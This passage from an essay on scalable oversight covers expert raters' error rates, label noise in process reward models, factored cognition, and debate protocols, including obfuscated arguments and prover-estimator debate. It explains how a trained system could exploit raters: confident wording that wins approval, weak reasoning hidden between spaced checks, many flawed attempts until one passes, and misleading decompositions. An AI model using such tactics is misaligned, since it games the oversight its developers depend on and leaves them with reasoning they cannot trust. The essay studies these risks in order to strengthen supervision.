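Readers could also detect fewer wrong explanations once a model has been trained against them, because the clues they rely on may disappear. When Si and colleagues' readers correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself. One explanation said that a claim about the death and burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes was false, and then gave details that confirmed it. ChatGPT, which wrote the explanations, had not been trained against these readers. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training made the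 arguments more consistent, which would remove this clue.

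## How often do experts miss an error in a single step?

Most of the readers in those experiments were students or online workers, but a developer could hire experts instead. Mathematicians and medical researchers check other people's reasoning as part of their jobs, and experiments have tested how well they do it. In one small study, mathematicians rejected every short proof that had a serious flaw. Medical reviewers found only about three in ten of the major errors that researchers had planted in papers. Mathematicians also disagree about some steps even when nobody has overlooked anything, because they differ on how much a step may leave unsaid.

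### Eight mathematicians check eight proofs

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematics professors think aloud while they checked short proofs in number theory. All eight did research and had refereed papers, though none specialised in number theory. Weber presented four arguments (a to d) as students' attempts to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n, and four harder ones (e to h) as submissions to an expository journal.

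| Argument | Sound? | Judged valid | Judged invalid | No firm verdict | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | No | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| b | Yes | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | Disputed | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| d | No | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| e | Yes | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| f | No | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| g | Yes | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| h | Yes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The mathematicians made 24 judgments of the three flawed arguments (a, d and f) and never accepted one. They did much better than the students and online workers, but 24 judgments is a small sample. If experts accepted 12% of such arguments, they would still reject all 24 about one time in twenty. Two of the flaws were also obvious. The second line of argument d, for example, assumes that n is a multiple of 3, which is what the student had to prove.

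Weber wrote argument f, whose flaw is less obvious. It relies on the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This is false for 21, whose prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. All eight mathematicians rejected the argument, but it was a single attempt. A model in training can make thousands of attempts and repeat whichever kind evaluators accept.

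The only false alarm came from a mathematician who rejected argument b because its first three lines were awkward.

Weber also counted how the mathematicians responded in the 225 cases where one of them read a claim that could be judged. They accepted the claim immediately in 122 cases, rejected it in 20 and could not decide in 6. In the other 77, they were unsure at first and then found a reason to accept it. They worked out something close to a full proof in 15 of these, gave an informal reason in 33, relied only on examples in 19 and did something else in 10. In total, they accepted the claim in 199 cases and came close to proving it in 15. Many of the other accepted claims were obvious, and proving every line would make reading mathematics unreasonably slow.

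Some of the checks were quick. To test the claim that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 whenever a is even, a mathematician tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on. The same person tested whether every whole number is a power of two times an odd number, said that 6 is "2 cubed times 3" (which is 24), and accepted the claim. Both claims are true, but a false claim can pass the same kind of check if it holds for small numbers. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at 40.

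Weber offers two explanations for this reliance on examples. The mathematicians may have seen how to turn an example into a proof without doing so, or they may have settled for being fairly confident. In interviews afterwards, they said they used their understanding of the subject to judge when they could rely on examples. A rater working outside their own field would have less of that understanding.

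Six of the eight also said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Four said they would be more likely to think an odd-looking claim was wrong if a student had written it. One of these four explained that the steps in a colleague's proof were probably correct and the reader had to work to understand them. That is reasonable if the colleague is usually right. Raters who have watched an AI system solve many hard problems might start to treat its odd-looking steps the same way, and would then stop rejecting steps just because they could not follow them.

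### Overlooking an error and tolerating a gap

Argument c goes straight from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. It doesn't mention the standard theorem that justifies this step, which is that a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. All eight mathematicians noticed the gap and knew how to fill it, but they gave different verdicts on the argument.

One mathematician who rejected the argument reasoned that the exercise would be pointless if the class already had this theorem, so the student must have skipped the main part of the work. Another called the proof correct but added that students could not use a theorem they had not yet proved. A third would not decide without knowing what the course had covered. None of them had missed anything, so hiring better mathematicians wouldn't have produced agreement, but telling them which theorems a step may take for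 granted probably would have.

A larger study also found substantial disagreement. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to say it was. Those who accepted the proof were less confident than those who rejected it. When the researchers showed them a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, most kept their verdict.

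If the people who accepted the proof had overlooked a flaw, hearing about it should have changed many of their minds. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity, and this seems the best reading. Some participants may also have been defending a verdict they had already given. A developer who asks raters to discuss their disagreements would face both problems.

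The disagreement is limited to some kinds of proof. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who agreed strongly about typical proofs that used standard methods. They differed over an argument based on a picture and another that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. Raters who can tell which of their verdicts are open to dispute could flag them, which is more useful than a verdict of "right" or "wrong" alone.

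Mathematicians agree much less about how good a proof is. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014), 112 mathematicians read a short published proof that, for any finite set of points not all on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. They rated how well words such as "careful", "precise" and "rigorous" described it. A statistical analysis sorted them into three groups. On average, the 51 mathematicians in one group gave the proof high marks for precision, and the 61 in the other two gave it low marks. Neither research area nor seniority explained the difference.

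This disagreement matters when wording instructions to raters. The PRM800K raters had to decide whether each step was both correct and reasonable. Experts can largely agree on whether an ordinary step is correct, but asking whether it is reasonable encourages the kind of judgment on which these 112 people differed.

### Planted errors in medical papers

In medicine, researchers have tested reviewers by inserting errors into real papers and counting how many the reviewers report. *Peer review* (Smith, 1997) describes an experiment that Fiona Godlee and two colleagues ran at the *BMJ*, the medical journal that Smith edited. They took a paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 responded. The median reviewer found two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

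A larger trial at the same journal tested whether training helps. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers, all reports of randomised trials. About 600 reviewers took part. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a package of exercises to do at home, and a third had no training. The second paper arrived two to three months later and the third about six months after that. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%, as Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*

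| Group | Major errors found, second paper | Major errors found, third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 of 9 | 2.71 of 9 |
| Workshop | 2.96 of 9 | 3.18 of 9 |
| Exercises at home | 3.14 of 9 | 3.37 of 9 |

Training helped reviewers find up to one more error in the second paper, but they still missed about two thirds of the errors. By the third paper, the remaining advantage was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the reviewers' earlier scores. More than 80% of the trained reviewers who gave an opinion had expected their reviews to improve. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

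Training had a clearer effect on whether reviewers recommended rejection. For the second paper, 92% of the home-exercise group did so, compared with 84% of the workshop group and 76% of the untrained group. The gap between the home-exercise and untrained groups was similar for the third paper (91% against 74%). Every paper in the trial deserved rejection, so the higher rates could mean that trained reviewers judged the papers better or only that they had become stricter. The trial included no sound papers, so it could not show whether false alarms also increased.

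The detection rates may be low partly because reviewers stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper. If so, the rates matter less for step labels, because raters in projects such as PRM800K also stop at the first mistake. But this can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who did *not* recommend rejection had no reason to stop early, and they found fewer errors than those who recommended it. The error that reviewers found most often in all three papers was biased assignment of patients to treatments. Fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection noticed it, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection.

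Judging a step is also easier in one respect than reviewing a paper, because a rater gives a verdict on each step in turn instead of searching several pages for problems. Experts therefore probably miss less than 70% of the errors in single marked steps, though we can't tell from these trials how much less. In the trials, some qualified reviewers recommended publishing a paper with nine major errors, even though they knew they were taking part in a study.

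### Mistakes in the reference solutions

Raters sometimes have a reference solution to compare with, as Uesato and colleagues' raters did, but this helps only if the reference is sound. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) checked the references in P-FOLIO, a collection of logic puzzles with solutions that people wrote step by step, citing the premises or earlier steps that each step depends on.

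Ansari and Liza had a language model translate each step into a logical formula. The program Z3 then tested whether the formula followed from the cited support by looking for a situation in which the support was true and the step false. When a step failed, they tested it again using all the puzzle's original premises. They examined by hand the 39 steps that still failed.

| Result | Steps | Share |
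|---|---|---|
| Follows from the support its writer cited | 1,075 | 82.4% |
| Follows only from the full set of premises | 191 | 14.6% |
| Fails because the writer reasoned wrongly | 21 | 1.6% |
| Fails because the model mistranslated the step | 11 | 0.8% |
| Fails because the dataset's own formulas were wrong | 7 | 0.5% |

In one of the 21 human errors, the writer started from the premise that the song "As It Was" is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century, and concluded that it is neither. The premise establishes only that at least one part of the description is false, so it does not rule out the 12th century. Common knowledge does rule it out, which may be why the mistake is easy to miss. The writer cited De Morgan's law as the justification but misapplied it. A rater who saw a true-sounding conclusion next to the name of a logical rule might well approve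 the step.

The 1.6% error rate is low, and some of the 21 steps only inherit a mistake from an earlier one. But the puzzles were short, and people had already cross-checked the P-FOLIO solutions, so the mistakes had survived at least one round of human checking. The rate also comes from the cleaner part of the collection. Ansari and Liza kept 386 of the 868 solutions with a definite answer and dropped the rest because their formulas were unreadable, needed repair or did not support the stated answer. A bad translation could also let a faulty step pass. In 50 passing steps that they examined, Ansari and Liza found 46 faithful translations and one error that could have produced a misleading pass.

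For every step with a real mistake, about nine others stated something true but cited too little support for it. The same distinction divided the mathematicians over argument c. A strict rater would mark both kinds of step wrong, while a lenient rater would mark only the mistakes wrong, so they would disagree on almost 15% of the steps even if neither misread anything.

### What label errors do to a process reward model

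A process reward model learns from raters' wrong labels as well as their right ones. Let p be the probability that a step is right, a the probability that a rater accepts a wrong step, and b the probability that a rater rejects a right one. A reward model that has learned the labels perfectly will give the step a score of

score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

If a and b are the same for every step, the errors act as random noise. They push the scores closer together, but a step that is more likely to be right still gets a higher score as long as a + b is less than 1. A developer can compensate for this noise by collecting more labels.

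Shared errors are different. Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters accept 20% of wrong steps when the wording is plain but 60% when it is smooth and confident, and that they reject 10% of right steps in either case.

| Step | Probability of being right | Score if a = 0.2 for all steps | Score if a = 0.6 for smooth steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Smooth wording | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

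Random errors by raters still leave the better step with the higher score, but when raters share an error, the step that is probably wrong scores higher, and a model trained on these scores will learn to write smoothly whether or not it is right. Collecting more labels makes this worse, if anything, because the reward model learns the raters' weakness more precisely. The problem arises even if only some raters make the mistake, as long as it is more common for one recognisable kind of step.

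Random errors can still mislead a reward model trained on limited data. It can mistake a few of them for a pattern, and a system trained against it may learn to exploit that pattern. Random false alarms also limit how high a correct step can score. If raters reject 10% of correct steps, a correct step scores 0.9, and under the product rule ten of them score only 0.35 together. This creates another incentive to merge steps.

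Differences in raters' standards also affect what a model is rewarded for. Of the seven mathematicians who gave a verdict on argument c, two accepted it. A reward model trained on many verdicts split this way would give steps with that kind of gap a score of about 0.29. A model would score higher by filling the gap, but if it could not, it would still score higher by leaving the gap than by writing something that every rater recognises as false.

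The studies suggest that different experts make some of the same mistakes. Medical reviewers noticed biased assignment of patients most often and did particularly badly on errors about the study's context. Mathematicians sometimes accept claims that hold for a few small numbers, and many give a trusted author the benefit of the doubt. A system could learn to exploit any of these habits, but none of the studies trained one against the experts, so it is not known how easily this would happen.

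### Several raters and more time

Careful projects can have several people judge each step, look again at the steps on which they disagree and allow more time, rather than rely on one hurried expert. How much several raters help depends on how the developer combines their verdicts. The figures below assume that three raters make mistakes independently.

| What happens | One rater | Majority of three | At least one of three |
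|---|---|---|---|
| Catching an error that each rater notices 90% of the time | 90% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Catching an error that each rater notices 29% of the time | 29% | 20% | 64% |
| Rejecting a right step that each rater rejects 5% of the time | 5% | 0.7% | 14% |

Majority voting works well for errors that most raters notice, but for errors that most raters miss it is worse than relying on one person, because a rater who notices the error is usually outvoted. Rejecting any step that a single rater objects to catches far more of these errors but nearly triples the false alarms. It would be better for the objector to explain the problem and the others to check the explanation. This should work when the other two raters overlooked the error. The calculus proof suggests it would work less well when they saw the error and thought it acceptable.

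Real errors also vary in difficulty, which reduces the benefit of adding reviewers because they mostly find the same easy errors again. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing each of four easy errors in a medical paper, and a 4% chance of noticing each of the other five. One reviewer will then find 2.6 of the nine errors on average, close to the actual result. Three reviewers will find 4.3 and ten will find 5.7. If all nine errors were equally hard to notice, ten reviewers would find 8.7.

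Checking the steps on which raters disagree is a good way to find careless slips and unclear instructions, but it cannot find an error that every rater accepts. As Inglis and Aberdein point out, mathematicians can reach a spurious consensus if they are all wrong in the same way. Discarding disputed steps is also a problem, because Uesato's raters agreed least about the reasoning behind right answers, and this would remove many of the cases for which step labels are most needed.

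More time helps raters who know they are unsure. Four of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study could not decide whether argument e was valid, and one of the four thought it probably was but wanted longer to confirm it. Nobody spent more than twenty minutes on a proof, whereas a referee may take weeks. Extra time helps less with a claim that a reader accepts at once, as happened with more than half of the claims in that study, because the reader has no reason to go back to it.

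Mathematics has another safeguard after refereeing. According to Greiffenhagen, mathematicians come to accept a result through its later use, not through publication alone. People who build on a false result may eventually run into a contradiction. Raters usually label a step before anyone has built on it, and under MONA they have to. Developers could still use failures discovered later to teach raters what to look for, but the AI would already have been rewarded for the step that fooled them.

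## Can every step look right while the whole is wrong?

Better instructions, expert raters and second opinions can make verdicts on single steps more reliable. A developer still has to use those verdicts to judge the whole, which is difficult. In experiments, people have approved every part of an argument for a false conclusion. Researchers have also found arguments in which an expert cannot say which part is wrong, even when the expert knows that the conclusion is false.

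### The case for small questions

Anyone who can add can check one line of a ledger, even if the ledger has a million entries and is too long to take in as a whole. If every line is right, so is the total. Defenders of decomposition apply this to reasoning in general. If a conclusion is false, either some step is false or the conclusion does not follow from the steps. If we count that final inference as a step too, at least one step must be wrong. A rater who cannot judge the whole therefore only has to be reliable on small questions, provided that somebody can divide the work that finely. Ought calls this approach *factored cognition*. The AI could even do the dividing, since splitting a task is itself a task that people can demonstrate and judge.

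On Filan's podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Elizabeth Barnes explained how training could build on this through a method called iterated amplification. A developer first trains a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. A person can then split a larger task and pass the parts to that model, and a second model learns to imitate the whole team. Repeating this produces models that imitate larger and larger teams, although no person ever does more than a small task.

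Judging steps in isolation can also reduce bias. In Park and colleagues' study, readers reported more errors in arguments whose verdicts they disliked. A rater who sees only one step often can't tell which verdict it supports.

### Film reviews and books

Ought (2020) tested the idea in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim, whether it was true or false, with subclaims, and supported each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

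The judges had not read the review. Some saw the subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if every subclaim was true. Others saw the quotations and estimated how likely a subclaim was. If any step looked weak, the main claim counted as false.

The experiment covered 49 arguments, 25 of them for false claims, with about four steps each and seven or eight judgments per step. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the results depended on how strictly Ought combined their estimates:

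| A step fails if | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Almost any judge puts it below 23% | 1 of 25 | 14 of 24 |
| About a quarter of judges put it at 50% or lower | 9 of 25 | 12 of 24 |

The steps did help, since judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. But the researchers picked the strict rule after seeing the data, because it let few false claims through, and it rejected most of the true ones. Dividing the arguments further, into subclaims, did not clearly help. Under a similarly chosen rule, judges who saw the main claim and a few quotations, but no subclaims, got 65% of the claims right, compared with 69% for judges who saw the full arguments.

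In eight of the nine false acceptances under the looser rule, judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's *political statement* reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. Both sound relevant, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could answer only with quotations, which can't show that evidence is missing.

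Ought hoped that deeper arguments and better instructions would improve the results. Wei Dai later commented under *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and that there seemed to have been no further updates.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI went further and trained a model this way in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a single summary of the whole book. Raters wrote and compared summaries of one piece of text at a time, so they could supervise the training without reading the book. People who had read the books then graded the final summaries. About 5% matched the quality of human-written ones, and many read like lists of events.

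Some of the mistakes came from splitting the text into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A rater who saw only the same passage would have had little reason to object, and a mistake like this can carry into every summary built on it.

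### One flaw in fifty steps

Errors by raters also build up over a long argument. The rates below are illustrative, and they treat every verdict as independent of the others. Suppose a rater misses a flawed step 30% of the time and never rejects a sound one. A chain of reasoning with one flaw then passes 30% of the time, whether it has five steps or five hundred, because the extra sound steps give the rater no further chance to catch the flaw. If a system can try ten different flawed versions, the chance that at least one passes is

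1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Three separate flaws in one chain would all get through only 2.7% of the time, so a system that cannot solve a problem does best by getting every step right except one.

Raters also reject some sound steps, which makes them much more likely to reject a sound chain if it is long. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per step, a sound 50-step chain passes with probability 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%, so the rater rejects 64% of such chains. The obvious responses are to make the rater more lenient, or to accept these rejections and make the rater stricter. The table compares three raters on chains of 50 steps.

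| Rater | Misses a flaw | Rejects a sound step | Sound chain passes | Chain with one flaw passes | At least one of ten flawed chains passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% | 5% | 7.7% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| Middling | 30% | 2% | 36% | 11% | 69% |
| Lenient | 50% | 0.5% | 78% | 39% | 99% |

The strict rater rejects more than nine in ten sound chains. Even so, a system that submits ten flawed chains is as likely to get one approved as a system that submits a single sound one. If a system that can write sound chains also submits ten, the strict rater would approve at least one of them 55% of the time. The danger is therefore greatest on problems the system cannot solve.

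A second rater could review every rejected step and overrule the first. With two middling raters, false alarms fall to 0.04% per step and 98% of sound chains pass. But a flawed step now has two chances to be approved, so it gets through 51% of the time instead of 30%.

Real verdicts are not independent, and a system that has found a kind of flaw its rater regularly misses doesn't need ten attempts.

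Checking fewer steps would reduce both the cost and the false alarms, but then a developer has to decide where to check. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, works this out for a related problem, which is to trace a good or bad final result back to the step that caused it. Let Δ² measure how much difference it makes to the state of the work, immediately afterwards, whether a step was good or bad. If each later step preserves at most a fraction η of that difference, then at most ηᵏΔ² remains after k steps. With n final results to learn from, a trainer can trace them back over roughly

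ln(nΔ²) ÷ ln(1/η) steps

For n = 10,000, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, this comes to 47 steps, so a 50-step process needs at least one check. Evenly spaced checks are best for the step that is hardest to trace when every step blurs the difference equally. If some steps blur it more, the best schedule puts more checks around them. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checks, even spacing gave 40–47% lower worst-case error than bunched or random checks.

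The result also limits the theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes needs little more data than learning from steps. Emadi argues that the theorem's assumption about data coverage does not hold in long processes where every step may fail.

This advice is useful for deciding where feedback is most informative, but it doesn't cover a system that is trying to win approval. Emadi treats an unreliable check as added noise, whereas a persuasive step biases the rater toward approval. If checks are spaced out and each covers a single step, a system could also learn to put its weak reasoning in the steps between checks. Having each check cover everything since the last one would address this, but it would give the rater a larger and harder question to answer.

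### Letting an opponent find the flaw

Debate is a way to avoid checking every step. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue over a question in short statements while a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. An agent that can find the flawed step in its opponent's argument only has to show the judge that step.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second model claims that a certain function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function to show that it doesn't. The second disputes a line of the trace that relies on a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different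 version. The judge can check the version number without understanding the program.

If the opponent in a debate can always say which half of an argument contains the flaw, 20 rounds are enough to find one bad step among a million. In theory, debate between ideal players could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how OpenAI tried this with people in late 2019. Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle argued before a judge who did not, one for the right answer and one for a wrong one. In one puzzle, the judge had to decide whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably,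 even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the subject. The team therefore made the debaters state numbered claims and pursue one disputed claim at a time. This exposed flaws in how the claims fit together rather than in any single claim.

Some arguments used a term in two senses. A debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases", so water spills over the side of the tub. The first claim is true if "iceberg" means only the ice, because the remaining ice displaces more water than before. But water spills over only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases, and it doesn't. When challenged on either claim, the debater could choose the meaning that made it true. Two raters who judged the claims separately could both approve in good faith, one taking "iceberg" to mean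 only the ice and the other taking it to mean the ice and air together.

Barnes and colleagues' remedy, called cross-examination, lets a debater's opponent question a copy of the debater that has not seen which claim is under attack. They illustrate it with a debater who falsely claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the copy says that "between" excludes 5, the second count is wrong. If the copy says it includes 5, then 5 has been counted twice and the sum is wrong. Saving a copy of an AI model is easy, but the team had to approximate this with people.

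The dishonest debater also often broke a problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. In a simple case from Ought's film reviews, an expert supported the false claim that a film features high-school activists by quoting the review's references to "kids" and "brats". The claim looks likely from those quotations alone. The review mentions elsewhere that one of the activists has graduated from college, but the evidence against the claim was too scattered to fit into a short rebuttal. Each judge answered correctly given the evidence supplied, but the choice of evidence had already determined the result.

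An argument can also leave out a case. Suppose someone tries to prove that the square of every whole number is greater than zero by checking positive numbers and then negative ones. Both checks are right, but the conclusion is false for zero. The team later added a question to every round about whether the claims, taken together, support the answer. This lets a judge reject an argument because of such a gap, though Park and colleagues' readers missed omissions more often than any other kind of error.

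### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

These repairs did not solve one problem. While playing both sides of a debate, Barnes considered which of two pipes would squirt water further. Barnes was confident that, without friction, they had to squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not identify the mistake, even knowing everything both sides were thinking.

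Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called this the obfuscated arguments problem. An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument that both debaters know or suspect is wrong, although neither can locate the faulty step. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its prime factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't reliably say which, because that would mean making progress towards finding the factors, which nobody can do.

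They also give an example in formal logic, which works for any false conclusion. The version here is equivalent but uses simpler wording. Let a, b and c be three digits of pi so far along that nobody has calculated them. A debater wants to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and makes four claims:

1. Digit a is even, or digit b is even.
2. Digit a is even, or digit b is odd.
3. Digit a is odd, or digit c is even, or 2 + 2 = 5.
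4. Digit a is odd, or digit c is odd, or 2 + 2 = 5.

Digit b cannot be both odd and even, so claims 1 and 2 together imply that a is even. In the same way, claims 3 and 4 imply that a is odd or 2 + 2 = 5. Since a is even, 2 + 2 = 5. The logic is valid, so one of the claims must be false, and which one depends on the digits:

| Digit a | Digit b | Digit c | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Odd | Either | 1 |
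| Odd | Even | Either | 2 |
| Even | Either | Odd | 3 |
| Even | Either | Even | 4 |

To anyone who doesn't know the digits, each claim is about 75% likely to be true. The debater can split every claim in two by adding "or digit d is even" to one copy and "or digit d is odd" to the other, with a new unknown digit each time. A true claim becomes two true ones, and a false claim becomes one true and one false. After eight rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. If a judge could have the digits worked out for 20 randomly chosen claims, they would find the false one about 2% of the time. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each claim has roughly a one in a thousand chance of being wrong.

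Nobody would fall for an argument about the digits of pi, but the same method works with plausible claims. The debater looks for a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything. Barnes and Christiano found they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

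An honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one, because it can also be long and ruined by one mistake. A dishonest opponent can say that a sound argument must contain an error somewhere, and an honest opponent has to say the same about an obfuscated one. Any claim the judge checks will be right in the sound argument and almost always right in the obfuscated one. The researchers wrote out less than half of one honest argument and already had about 30 claims. The debaters' largest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, a difference few judges can reliably detect.

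Steps that each look right but add up to a wrong whole are a more serious problem for step-by-step supervision than persuasive wording. No individual claim has to be misleading, and a system might honestly rate each one as probable. A better rater doesn't help much, since even the best available expert may not know which step is wrong. Iterated amplification has the same weakness if the model divides a task into questions it cannot answer.

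Readers suggested making both debaters write out their whole argument in terms the judge understands, and letting the opponent quote any unsupported passage. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that many are not, because a computation that is short for an AI can be far too long in a form that people can follow. Readers also suggested debating whether the argument is obfuscated. An expert may well sense that it is, but this sense often comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to justify to a layperson.

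The evidence comes from a small group of people working on a few physics puzzles. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that the team had not tested this systematically. The logical example shows that such arguments exist for any false claim, but how often a system in training would find convincing ones is unknown.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the opponent's task from finding the flaw to estimating probabilities. In their version, a *prover* gives an answer and splits it into subclaims, and the opponent, called the *estimator*, states how probable each one is. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover splits that subclaim further, and the process repeats until a person can judge the question directly.

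If p is the estimator's probability, the prover's reward at the end is

s × (v − p)

where v is 1 if the person judges the subclaim true and 0 if false, and s is +1 if the prover called p too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In earlier rounds there is no human verdict, so the protocol tests whether the estimator's probabilities for the new subclaims are consistent with its probability for the claim they came from. Later rounds carry more weight, so that an estimator caught lying late in the debate loses more than it gained earlier.

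Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. If the prover picks one and calls 90% too low, and a person judges it immediately, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover gains nothing by obfuscating, because the estimator's uncertainty is justified. But if all ten subclaims are true and the prover knows it, the prover gains 0.1 every time.

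The method's main limitation is that this gain is small. An estimator who wants to reject a sound argument can also falsely claim that one of its ten parts is wrong, and loses only 0.1 by lying. The guarantee for honest provers therefore needs an assumption called *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of changing.

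For an argument that needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. In the paper's example of a more stable argument, two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, and the conclusion is that most do. A critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4, and an estimator that denied the conclusion outright would have to misjudge at least one study by 0.25 or more. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds, so for five rounds it is about 1,000 when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10.

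An honest prover that knows the answers to all the subclaims can expect a positive reward against any estimator if the argument is stable. Without stability, a capable enough estimator can still keep a dishonest prover's average reward low, using not much more computation than the prover. The method therefore rejects arguments it cannot assess, including sound ones. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, because a single error invalidates a proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to a computer proof checker.

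An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who have since joined the project found and fixed the error. The corrected version, from July 2026, says that the protocol *mitigates* the problem, which is more accurate than the "avoiding" in its title. It shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but the procedure for constructing one requires knowing the right answers in advance, so ordinary training would have to find a good estimator some other way. The computation the estimator needs also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, the bound includes a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion.

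The paper reports no training experiments and lists them as the next task. Tests with people give some support to simpler forms of debate. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an experiment where members of New York University's debate team argued about a story that the judges had not read. Judges did significantly better when they heard two opposing debaters than when they heard a single advocate, who might be defending the wrong answer. The experiment covers only one kind of task, and debaters who know the story can usually point to the relevant passage, so it is weak evidence about arguments whose flaw neither side can find.

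Prover-estimator debate also depends on the human rater in its final round, whose verdict the theorems treat as the truth. If people reliably approve a certain kind of false statement, a prover earns reward for ending its arguments with such statements, and an estimator that predicts the approval does better than one that predicts the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems their protocol leaves open.

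## What can a person still check when the work is beyond them?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have a computer check mathematical proofs, as mathematicians already do when a proof is too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a 17-million-line computer proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the help of the company's model, Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The people who certified it had checked the statement that the code was meant to prove, but they had not followed the argument and relied on software to check it.

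### How Lean checks a proof

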